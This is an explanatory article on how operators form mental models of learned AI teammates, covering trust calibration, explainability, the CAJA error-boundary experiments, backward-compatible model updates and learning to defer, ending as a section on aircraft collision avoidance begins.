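# Mental models of autonomous AI teammates: why operators find learned systems hard to understand

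## What a mental model of an AI teammate is, and why learned systems resist one

A mental model is a person's simplified internal account of a system, which they use to describe, explain and predict it. People form one for almost every machine they use. Its accuracy matters most when the machine acts with some independence, because its operator (the person who works with it, supervises it or can overrule it) has to anticipate what it will do and notice when it is about to go wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, call such a machine an AI teammate when it carries out part of a shared task. Many AI teammates learn their behaviour from data or practice instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, and operators find it hard to form a good mental model of these learned systems.

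Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare how a pilot treats an autopilot and an autonomous drone. The pilot sets a heading and altitude on the autopilot and then treats it as part of the aircraft's controls, even though the flight's safety depends on its decisions. The same pilot would probably refuse a dangerous mission on which the drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life would depend on the drone too, but the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas with the drone the pilot has to give up control and trust it to help at the right moment and respond to the same threats.

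Lyons and colleagues use "automation" for machines that do a narrow job within limits a designer fixed in advance, and "autonomy" for machines that can adapt to new situations and have some authority to direct their own actions. They admit that the distinction depends partly on the observer, since both kinds of machine run algorithms. But the operator's position changes, because an operator who cannot see which conditions determine a machine's actions has to guess at its goals and abilities.

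### Mental models of machines

The idea of a mental model is older than the term. Kenneth Craik described thinking as the use of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a psychological theory in the early 1980s. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) traces this history and draws on Donald Norman's description of mental models in practice as full of shortcuts and missing large areas. Norman's example is a person who presses a calculator's clear key many more times than necessary. Because the habit always works, the person never corrects the belief that the extra presses are needed.

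A mental model has to leave things out to be usable. Jens Rasmussen, whose work on control tasks Andrews and colleagues also draw on, suggested that people keep several models of one system at different levels of detail and use the one that suits the task. An operator can therefore work without knowing the millions of numbers inside a neural network, but the operator's model has to predict correctly in the situations where something depends on the prediction. Even a small error there can have serious consequences. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's ignore list, and who may therefore send confidential data to an outside company without noticing.

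A mental model differs from situation awareness, a term that Mica Endsley developed in studies of air combat and military command. Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot's long-standing knowledge of how the autopilot behaves near its limits is part of a mental model. Knowing that the autopilot is engaged now and will level off in a few seconds is situation awareness, which the pilot gains by applying the model's expectations to the current situation. Researchers often assess mental models by measuring situation awareness, for instance by halting a simulation and asking the operator what is happening, but a tired operator with an excellent model may still give bad answers.

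Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Norman distinguished the system, the engineer's model of it, the user's model of it, and the researcher's model of the user's model. A published study contains only the last of these. Researchers build it by watching operators at work, interviewing them, giving them questionnaires, logging their actions and eye movements, or asking them to map how the main concepts of the task relate. These methods are imperfect because people can't reliably describe their own reasoning, and their behaviour depends on workload, stress and fatigue as well as on their mental model. Questions can also change the model. Andrews and colleagues note that an operator who has to say how trustworthy an AI is may become more sceptical of it.

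The methods also differ in what they measure. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Older research on computing distinguished functional models (what the system does) from structural ones (how it works inside). The review also found studies built around analogies with familiar things, and others that framed the system as something like a person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) applies item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to estimate ability and difficulty from answers, to people's perceptions of AI agents. Scores from these different methods can't be converted into one another, so a claim that an explanation "improved mental models" means little unless the reader knows which questions the participants answered.

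### Shared mental models

Sharolyn Converse, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas extended the theory to teams in 1993. If teammates understand the task and each other in similar ways, each can predict what the others need and act without much talk. Their shared mental model is the overlap between their separate models that gives them compatible expectations. Converse and colleagues proposed that each person holds up to four models, covering the task, the equipment, the other members and the way the team interacts. Later researchers mostly use two, a task model and a team model.

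Shared mental models help human teams. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, which Andrews and colleagues cite, similarity in members' models of both the task and the team predicted performance. But Nancy Cooke, who developed many of the measures in this field, warned that team members could all hold the same knowledge and all be wrong. Agreement is enough for a convention, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, but knowledge of an aircraft's flight characteristics also has to be correct.

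With an AI teammate, the accuracy of the operator's mental model matters more. Engineers set much of the system's behaviour before the operator uses it, including its vocabulary, the order in which it takes turns and the commands it accepts. Andrews and colleagues observe that there is one correct set of expectations on those points, and the human has to learn it. The system will not adapt to the operator. Any AI system represents its work in some way, which can loosely count as a task model, but a system built for one task generally has nothing like a team model and makes no inferences about its user. Andrews and colleagues also reported that no study had yet collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team.

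In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants played the commander of a craft in Mars orbit and judged whether conditions allowed a probe to land. The researchers compared these judgements with those of an AI mission computer, whose answers they had written in advance. *TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026) collected real judgements from 241 people and 200 language-model agents, who did not work together but placed the same items on the same scales, such as bungee jumping on a scale from stressful to thrilling. People agreed slightly more with the agents whose personality profiles were closest to their own than with random ones, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations.

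Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, tracked how partners' mental models diverged during a joint task. In each of twenty two-person teams, a spotter with written descriptions of the targets verbally guided a photographer with strong binoculars towards them. A language model identified 1,447 discrepancies between the partners' beliefs in the transcripts. Most were omissions, where one partner's model lacked something that the other's contained, and false beliefs were rare. Both partners were human, but the method needs only a dialogue, so researchers could in principle apply it to conversations between a person and an AI. However, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, still describe learning between people and AI agents as often one-sided, with the person learning about the AI while the AI maintains no model of the person.

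A machine's model of its partner may not improve team performance. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI, What Are They Really Talking About?* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which an agent's ability to reason about its partner's mind had no significant effect on team performance, but the human's understanding of the agent did help. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) likewise reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but did not change performance. These two results come from particular tasks, but they suggest that, for now, the operator's mental model is worth improving first.

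### Tool or teammate

The word "teammate" seems to overstate what a machine is if it has no model of its partner. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, opposes the term, arguing that designers cannot build machines that live up to it and that users will end up misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person who stays in control.

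The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee on the use of AI in US military operations, answers this objection. The committee concedes that current systems fall well short of being effective teammates, but keeps the word because it describes what designers should aim for. Researchers define a team as a group whose members depend on each other in pursuing a common goal. A search dog can be a member in this sense, though nobody expects it to search as a human would, while a soldier's helmet or map cannot, however useful it is. Team members need not have equal authority, and the report notes wide agreement that a human should be in charge.

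In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) opened an online discussion of the same question among human factors researchers. Cooke suggested that people think of machine teammates as members of another species. Michael Rayo, an engineer, thought "tool" was the more dangerous label in one respect, because it hides the effect a machine has on its user's thinking when it turns data into a conclusion. Stephen Gilbert doubted that either label helps, because he thought what matters is whether each person knows what the agent can do for them and to them.

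Gilbert's point seems right for design, but it does not refute Shneiderman's. A label is part of the first mental model an operator receives, and "teammate" brings expectations from human teams, such as mutual help and common sense, that a system may not meet. The committee's definition is safe only if operators also hear what it leaves out. With that warning, "teammate" can mean a job in a shared task.

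### How a learned system gets from a situation to an action

Suppose the drone wingman turns away just as a hostile aircraft appears. Its sensors may have missed the aircraft, which would be a fault in its world model, or whatever the system represents, explicitly or implicitly, about its surroundings and how they change. Or it may have detected the aircraft correctly but put saving fuel above staying close, which would be a fault in its decision model, the way it gets from what it represents to an action. The pilot sees the same turn in both cases, but needs to know which fault caused it to predict when the drone might leave again. The first fault might recur in haze, for example, and the second whenever fuel runs low.

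*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a planned experiment to test this ability. A person and an AI agent would build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The researchers would add random faults to the agent's perception, decision-making or execution of actions, and see whether participants could work out why it deviated from what they expected.

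The separation between world model and decision model is easy to draw in a system that engineers build from labelled parts, but much harder to find in one trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over many attempts. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. In a small problem, the policy can be a table with one row per situation, and a person can look up any row. Larger problems have too many situations for a table, so engineers use a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with numbers that training adjusts. The network takes in camera pixels or sensor readings and outputs an action. Training does not require the network to keep its world model separate from its decision model, or to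 hold either in a form that a person would recognise.

A small example with apartment rents shows how quickly the meaning drains away. It comes from Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, who took part in a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US defence research agency. They start with a formula that predicts rent from an apartment's area and its number of bedrooms:

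rent = 2.1 × area + 0.6 × bedrooms + 500

Anyone can read this. Each unit of area adds 2.1 to the rent, each bedroom adds 0.6, and there is a base of 500. An apartment with an area of 800 and two bedrooms comes to about 2,181. Now let the inputs pass through two intermediate quantities, or hidden features, before they reach the rent:

z₁ = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232

z₂ = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500

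rent = 0.2 × z₁ − 0.4 × z₂ − 125

These three lines are a separate illustration and do not reproduce the first formula, though the size of the difference is hard to see by looking. Multiplied out, they give −0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms + 28.6, so the predicted rent falls as the apartment grows, and the apartment above would rent for about −357. Druce and colleagues do not mention this, which rather strengthens their point. The hidden features are also odd, because both are rescaled versions of the area plus twice the number of bedrooms, a well-defined quantity that landlords and tenants have no name for.

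A reader can still reduce this example to one short formula by hand, because every step is a weighted sum. Neural networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero, so no single short formula holds for all inputs. They may also have thousands or millions of hidden features. A trained network need not contain any part that corresponds to "enemy", "fuel" or "bedroom", and if it does, someone has to find it.

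### Unfamiliar concepts, and rewards that ignore predictability

Learned systems are hard to model for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is representation mismatch, which means that the system uses features or concepts different from those its operator can see or name. Druce and colleagues describe a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. The operator would like an explanation such as "it would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing," but the system's inputs are pixels, not clothing. Someone has to map one description to the other, and a careless mapping gives misleading answers about what would have happened. In this example people at least have the concept of clothing, but a system that outperforms people may depend on a concept that nobody has yet, which cannot be translated until someone learns it.

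The other reason is that training rewards success at the task, and a policy gets no extra reward for being consistent or easy to anticipate. Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent played about as well as a person. It would head straight for an enemy and turn into a side street at the last moment, which looked like cunning. Yet their explanation software produced nothing sensible, and after a long search for errors they began to suspect the agent itself. They tried removing some or all of the enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, and moving the player elsewhere, and the score collapsed each time. They compare the agent to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, and had no general rule to explain.

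An observer who watched only ordinary play would have thought this agent had a strategy, and would have predicted its behaviour correctly until the board changed. Learning agents do not always memorise. Druce and colleagues trained two types of learning algorithm on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game made to vary from one round to the next. One type then coped with 90% of new variants, and the other, the type behind the Amidar agent, with 80%. But designers have to check for memorising, because an agent's score in familiar conditions does not reveal it.

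The two difficulties call for different remedies. Where the concepts do not match, a designer can describe the system's behaviour in the operator's terms or teach the operator new ones. If the behaviour has no simple pattern, describing it will not help, and the designer has to change the training or choose a simpler policy. When a system keeps learning after delivery, the National Academies committee expects operators' mental models to fall out of date as its capabilities and decisions change, however good the initial instruction.

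### Trust calibration and explanation

Operators act on their mental models when they accept, check or override a system's output. This behavior is called reliance, and trust is the attitude behind it. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See used "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. People misuse a machine when they trust it too much and leave a good one unused when they trust it too little.

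An operator's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be badly wrong in particular cases. If a system is right nine times in ten, an operator who thinks it 90% reliable and accepts everything it produces has judged it correctly overall but still accepts every error. Calibration in the stronger sense requires the operator to trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

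Lee and See describe several ways trust forms, which the National Academies committee applies to explanations. Trust can rest on feeling, on resemblance to something familiar, or on an understanding of the reasoning. Operators may trust a system that talks like a pilot as they would trust a pilot, whatever the content of its explanation. Understanding the reasoning is slower and sometimes beyond the operator, but only this kind of trust depends on whether the machine is right. The committee also cites studies in which explanations raised trust without telling people anything new. Lyons and colleagues' review includes a more encouraging result. When participants saw why a route planner recommended redirecting a drone, they complied twice as often, and their compliance no longer depended on how much they trusted the planner, apparently because they could rely on the reasons instead.

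Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods for explaining how a system works or why it made a particular decision. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which cover the whole model's behaviour, from local ones, which cover a single decision. The readable rent formula is a global explanation, while "This apartment costs 2,181, and 1,680 of that is due to its area" is a local one. An operator can hear many local explanations and still have little idea what the system will do in a case none of them covered.

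In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton drew a different distinction, based on where the explanation comes from, between transparency and post hoc explanation. A model can be transparent in three ways: a person can work through all of it in reasonable time, each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or people understand the training procedure well enough to know what it will produce. The plain rent formula meets the first two conditions, and large neural networks meet neither. The layered version meets only the first, because anyone can calculate its output by hand but nobody can say what z₁ represents.

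For such networks, designers turn to post hoc explanations, which a method or model produces after the decision. These can be a sentence of text, a highlighted region of an image or a set of similar past cases. The approach is attractive because it leaves the original system's performance untouched. But the explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and Lipton warned that designers who tune explanations to please people can end up with plausible but misleading ones. Srivastava and colleagues also criticize LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output, because a small change in the inputs can alter the explanation dramatically.

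Timing limits how much explanations can help. The National Academies committee's definition of "transparency" includes both display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, and explainability, which looks back at the reasons for an action. The committee judges that decisions in fast operations will depend mainly on the display, because nobody has time to absorb an explanation. Explanations come before or after the mission and improve the operator's mental model for next time. To be useful then, they have to give the operator some sense of the system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong.

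## Learning when an AI adviser is wrong: the assembly-line experiments

People can learn a system's error boundary by noticing which of its answers are wrong. How well they learn it depends on both the number and the pattern of the errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with CAJA, an open-source web game that imitates an assembly line. Objects pass by one at a time, and a worker labels each one as defective or not. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends a label. The worker can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing.

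The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defective object. In a study with real experts, differences in how well people understand the AI would be hard to separate from differences in their skill at the task. In CAJA, workers can improve only at recognising the objects that Marvin gets wrong.

The label that Marvin gives to an object x is h(x). The error boundary is a function f(x, h(x)), which is true if the label is correct and false if it is wrong. The decision boundary, by contrast, separates the objects that Marvin calls defective from the rest. The worker's mental model is a function m(x′), which is true for the objects on which the worker trusts Marvin. Here x′ contains only the features the worker can see, such as colour, shape and size. Marvin also has data on features the worker cannot see, such as the contents of a box. The worker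 loses money wherever m and f differ.

### The acceptance rule

A worker earns 4 cents for accepting a correct label, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for computing. If Marvin is right about an object with probability p, accepting its label brings on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so a worker should accept only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right about that object.

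Suppose 100 objects pass by, 20 of them are small circles, and Marvin is wrong about exactly those 20. A worker who accepts every label earns 80 × 4 cents = $3.20 and loses 20 × 16 cents = $3.20, for a total of zero. A worker who computes everything also ends with zero. A worker who knows that Marvin is wrong about small circles accepts 80 labels, computes the other 20 and earns $3.20. The worker therefore gains nothing from Marvin's overall accuracy without some knowledge of which objects it gets wrong.

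Partial knowledge of when the AI is wrong still helps, but how much it helps depends on the kind of mistake the worker makes. If 20 of the other objects are small squares, a worker who distrusts all small objects gives up 80 cents and still earns $2.40. If half of the small circles are blue, a worker who distrusts only the small red circles accepts ten wrong labels and earns $1.60. Bansal and colleagues call the first worker's model over-generalised and the second's over-fitted. With these payoffs, one wrong acceptance costs as much as four unnecessary checks, so it is better to err on the side of caution.

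One worker played a game in which Marvin erred on small circles. After an early loss, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its labels for small blue ones, and lost money several times. The worker then learned to override on the blue circles too, but immediately made a mistake on a red one. After that, the worker seemed to combine the two lessons and ignore colour. Most of the mistakes came before round 45, and play was almost perfect from then on. The rule had just two parts and the worker could see only three features, yet learning it took dozens of rounds, even with immediate feedback. A doctor who uses a system that predicts readmission within 30 days may wait a month to learn whether one prediction was right.

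### Which errors people could learn

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for each version of the game. They described Marvin's errors with logical formulas. A single condition such as "red" is a literal, and literals joined by "and" form a conjunction. "Red and square" is one conjunction with two literals, while "red and square, or small and circle" is two conjunctions. Because some features are easier to notice than others, they gave different workers different formulas of the same form, such as "blue and circle" in place of "red and square".

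Workers scored lower when the formula had two conjunctions than when it had one. They also scored lower when they saw more features, even if the extra features were unrelated to the errors, presumably because they had more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer error boundaries that can be described briefly, which they call parsimonious, and should leave out features that add little to the system's accuracy.

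The results for literals complicate that advice. Adding literals makes a formula longer and so less parsimonious, but for a given number of features, workers scored higher when the formula had more literals. The researchers suggest this is because extra literals make the errors more specific. "Small and red and circle" covers fewer objects than "small and circle", so a worker who has not learned it yet has fewer chances to lose money. A higher score may therefore reflect a less harmful error boundary rather than a better mental model. A designer would want errors that are both easy to describe and rare, but the score does not separate the two.

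Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt workers' performance more than complexity did. In the first experiments, Marvin was wrong whenever an object matched the formula and never otherwise. The researchers then varied the probability of an error for objects that didn't match the formula and for objects that did. With the pairs (0, 0.85) and (0, 0.7), Marvin was sometimes right about matching objects but still never wrong about the others. Workers learned these error patterns, though more slowly and with less trust in Marvin. With (0.15, 0.85), Marvin was sometimes wrong about both kinds of object, and the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50% throughout.

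The payoffs help to explain this. Outside the formula Marvin was still right 85% of the time, which is just enough to justify accepting, but the average gain fell from 4 cents to 1 cent per object (20 × 0.85 − 16). A worker with exactly the right rule would still lose 16 cents on about one acceptance in seven, and each loss would look like evidence against the rule. Keeping to the rule anyway would have given the right choice about 85% of the time, so the workers did far worse than they could have. A 15% error rate on objects where Marvin was supposedly safe to trust was enough to prevent learning, at least over the length of this game.

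Errors can look random to an operator even if they follow a strict rule. Suppose Marvin always fails on blue squares with metal inside, and 70% of blue squares contain metal. A worker who cannot see inside the boxes sees Marvin fail on 70% of blue squares, which is the (0, 0.7) boundary. Bansal and colleagues list this form of representation mismatch as one source of randomness, along with noise in the outcome and models that are kept simple and so get some borderline cases wrong. The last source creates a conflict for designers, because a simpler error boundary can also be more random.

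All these results exclude workers whose performance was in the bottom quarter, whom the researchers dropped to remove people who were clicking carelessly. This left about 19 of every 25 workers. But a low score can also come from a worker who tried and failed to learn the boundary, and the experiment was meant to measure such failures too. The average scores are therefore too high as estimates for people in general. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, reports that losses compared with perfect play fell to zero for most users, but this counts only the workers who remained.

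The effect on comparisons between versions is harder to predict. If 95% of workers learn an easy boundary and 75% learn a hard one, removing the bottom quarter of each group makes both look perfect and hides the difference. If the figures are 80% and 50%, the same cut raises them to 100% and 67%, and the difference grows slightly. The large contrasts, such as the failure with two-sided errors, would probably remain if all workers were included, since even the better workers did badly there. Small differences between groups of 19 are less certain. The exclusion also makes the results less applicable to a hospital or a cockpit, where operators who never learn the boundary would still be at work.

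### Updates that break what people have learned

A mental model that took dozens of rounds to build can become wrong as soon as the developer replaces the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, the group for which the doctor has learned to trust it.

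They tested this in CAJA with games of 150 rounds. Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after round 75. For one group, the boundary stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects it had previously got right. Compatible updates raised the team's score. The incompatible update lowered it below the score with no update, because workers had to learn the boundary again.

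The size of this effect depends heavily on the payoffs. A worker with perfect knowledge earns on average 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object before the update and 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the more accurate Marvin adds at most 15 cents, while a single wrong acceptance costs 16 cents, so an incompatible update could hardly have raised earnings in this game. Where mistakes do less harm, or where people use the new version for years, the extra accuracy could outweigh the losses during relearning.

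To measure the problem, the researchers defined a compatibility score for a new version h₂ of a system h₁:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors, but ordinary training does not produce such scores. The researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks, which were predicting reoffending, credit default and death in hospital. The second performed better on every task, but its compatibility with the first ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model of hospital deaths. Its new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old version had got right.

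A high score is not a guarantee either. Suppose the old version of the doctor's system is correct for 950 of 1,000 patients and the new version for 980. If the old version was right about all 20 patients the new one gets wrong, C is 930 ÷ 950, or about 0.98. Yet all 20 could be elderly patients whose predictions the doctor no longer checks, because the score ignores whether the user relies on the system in the cases where new errors occur. Bansal and colleagues define a stricter property, local compatibility, which requires the new version to be right wherever the user trusts the old one and the old one is right. But a developer would have to know each user's mental model to apply it. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, look for a better trade-off for individual users, since an update that improves overall performance may still hurt some of them.

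Developers can train for compatibility by changing the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The usual loss L is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λ_c × D, where D = L if the old version got the example right, and D = 0 otherwise

So an example that the old version got right counts 1 + λ_c times as much as any other. With λ_c = 1, a new error counts double. As developers raise λ_c, updates become more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy. Beyond some point, developers can avoid new errors only by giving up improvements. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, which worked less well, partly because the new version can copy the old one's mistakes.

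Compatible training helps only if people could learn the first version's error boundary. Someone must also decide that users' knowledge is worth protecting, which is harder to justify when developers replace a system every few months, as they do with language models.

### Training a model for the team's score

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) also asked whether a model's training should account for the person from the start. They argue that the most accurate model is not always the best one to work with, because if a person will solve the uncertain cases anyway, the model's accuracy on those cases adds nothing to the team's result.

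Their formula generalises the CAJA rule. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. A person who solves a case without the AI pays λ in time and effort and is right with probability a. If the model's confidence p is accurate, the two choices are worth on average

accept: p − β(1 − p) = (1 + β)p − β

solve: a − β(1 − a) − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

and the person should accept when p is at least

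c = a − λ ÷ (1 + β).

With 4 cents as the unit, CAJA has a = 1, λ = 1 and β = 4, which again gives a threshold of 0.8.

Now take a perfectly accurate person with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the values in most of their experiments. The threshold is 0.75, and each case the person solves is worth 0.5. Imagine two models that each face 100 cases:

| | Confident cases (95% sure) | Uncertain cases (below 75%) | Model's accuracy | Team's score |
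|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 right, 2 wrong | 42 right, 18 wrong | 80% | 36 + 30 = 66 |
| Model B | 57 right, 3 wrong | 20 right, 20 wrong | 77% | 54 + 20 = 74 |

Model B does no better than chance on its uncertain cases, but the person solves all of those. The team earns more with Model B because the person can safely accept 60 of its answers instead of 40.

To train for this, the researchers replaced the usual loss with the team's expected utility. If the model is confident enough for the person to accept its answer, the utility for each example is (1 + β)q − β, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Otherwise, it is the fixed value of the person solving the case. A new model is unsure about nearly everything, and while its confidence stays below the threshold, small changes to the model don't affect this fixed value, so training has no gradient to follow.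 The researchers therefore started from the most accurate model and adjusted it.

They tested the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones, using two types of model on each. Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The largest gain was 0.102, from 0.524 to 0.626, on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the argument. The model's accuracy on that dataset fell from 86% to 69%. On the hospital-deaths dataset, the gains were 0.066 and 0.049, with almost no loss of accuracy.

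Those figures overstate the method's benefit. On the credit-risk data, the retrained model learned to be uncertain about everything. Its team then scored 0.5, the score a perfect person gets by solving every case alone. The team's score with the original model was 0.487, so the gain of 0.013 came from making the person ignore the AI. The score on the reoffending data also ended at 0.5. It is useful to know that a model with 73% accuracy can make a team perform worse than it would with no model, but that is a reason not to deploy the model.

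A more serious problem is that expected utility depends on the model's stated probabilities, so a model scores higher for being right with 99% confidence than with 76%, even though the person gets the same reward either way. When the researchers counted actual rewards, the retrained models did worse in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all eight on real data. On the hospital-deaths data, the reward for the simpler type of model fell from 0.800 to 0.765. To check whether the training procedure was the cause, the researchers searched exhaustively through simple models with two features, and the mismatch between expected utility and actual reward remained. On some datasets the search found models that produced higher actual rewards, so better teammates can exist, but the retraining method did not reliably find them.

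No people took part in these experiments. The simulated person always follows the threshold and believes the model's stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous in practice, because models can fail in unexpected ways while still reporting high confidence. The table above proves their point that the most accurate model is not always the most useful one. It is much less certain that a developer can exploit this difference on real data.

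### Telling operators how their advisers fail

CAJA workers had to discover Marvin's errors for themselves, but a designer could also describe the errors in advance. Narayanan and Feigh (2025) tested this in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* with 80 people who each managed two AI agents in a simulated disaster. One agent suggested where to deliver food in a storm-struck city, and the other suggested where to put a generator. Each was right half the time. The agents also combined data on flooding and no-go areas into a summary map for the manager.

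The two agents' maps conflicted for half the participants, and one of the two could be wrong in each of 12 tasks. The maps always matched for the other half, but both were wrong in six of the tasks. Within each half, only some participants received instructions about how the agents processed information and why they erred.

When the maps matched, the instructions made no measurable difference to decision quality. Participants had no correct map to use, so knowing about the errors was little help. When the maps conflicted, the participants *without* instructions made better decisions on average. They took longer and opened more of the underlying data, apparently because seeing the disagreement made them more cautious. The instructed participants were faster, reported less mental effort and agreed with the agents more often. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the instructions initially gave these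 participants an "illusion of understanding".

They also stress that instructed participants improved over the 12 tasks by about one point per task on a 100-point scale, while the other group's improvement of 0.6 points per task was not statistically significant. But each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.4 points, so the two groups may have learned at the same rate. Instructed participants also accepted more suggestions (higher trust, in the terms of the previous section) but did not become measurably better at telling good ones from bad (better calibration).

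The experiment differs from CAJA in too many ways for a direct comparison, but it suggests that a description of a system's errors can replace some of the checking that would have caught them. Disagreement between two advisers gives an operator a warning that is not available with only one. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a study in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that researchers have done little to compare patterns of error directly. A system can also explain its individual answers, though Bansal's thesis found no significant benefit from this over showing the model's confidence.

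### Letting a machine decide who decides

If people struggle to learn an error boundary, perhaps a second machine can learn it for them. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2025) describes a "mentor" network that learns to predict another network's mistakes on images. Such a system could also send each case to either the AI or a person, so nobody would need to judge when to accept the AI's answer. Researchers call this learning to defer, and the component that makes the choice is the rejector.

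Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove limits on what a rejector can do. Their rejector estimates the probability that the person will be right about a case and passes the case to the person if that probability is higher than the model's confidence. They assume that the person, the model and the rejector are all calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches the true average within each group of cases. The groups may be broad, such as all patients over 70, or very narrow.

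Their central theorem is that the rejector makes the best possible choices if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is better. The more detailed a person's expertise, therefore, the finer the groups have to be. A rejector that represented an expert's strengths in full detail would contain much of the expert's knowledge, and the team might no longer need the expert.

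The greater difficulty arises when the person knows something that the machine cannot observe. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time for a group of patients with identical records. Their doctor also knows which of them take their medication, and this makes the doctor right 95% of the time for half of the patients and 55% for the rest. The doctor's average is 75%, so the rejector gives every case to the model and the team is right 80% of the time. Sending the first half to the doctor would raise that to 87.5%, but the rejector can't do this with any amount of data, because the records in the two halves are identical.

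Nalisnick and colleagues therefore think it better to combine the person's prediction with the model's when the person has a lot of private information, since the person's answer then carries some of that information into the result. One common method multiplies the model's probabilities by figures for how often people confuse one category with another, but this counts the same evidence twice if the person and the model are looking at the same thing. The researchers applied the method to nearly 29,000 human judgements of images and varied how well calibrated the model was. The best-calibrated model never produced the best combined predictions in these tests, but it did with skin-lesion images and a simulated person who saw only the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion.

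The theorem on delegation is a mathematical result that the researchers did not test on working teams. It assumes good calibration, which real people and models often lack, so a real rejector is likely to face the same limit and others. The doctor's errors look random to the machine because it lacks information the doctor has. In CAJA the reverse was true, and Marvin's errors could look random to the worker, who could not see inside the boxes.

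## An aircraft collision avoidance system computed by optimisation

An airline pilot who hears "Climb, climb" from the aircraft's collision avoidance system has no time to check the advice, whereas a worker in CAJA could check any of Marvin's labels by pressing a button. Designers expect the pilot to start responding within about five seconds, and standard procedures tell pilots to follow the system even if an air traffic controller says otherwise. The pilot has to rely on the advice and may learn only afterwards whether it was good.

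The system works mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. Once a second, it either issues an advisory such as "climb", "descend" or "level off", or stays silent. Its sensors are imperfect, nobody on board knows what the other crew will do next, and pilots differ in how fast they react. Staying silent at the wrong moment can kill everyone on both aircraft, but needless advisories take an aircraft away from the altitude its controller expects, possibly towards a third aircraft, and pilots who hear too many of them stop trusting the system.

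### Hand-written rules that few people understood

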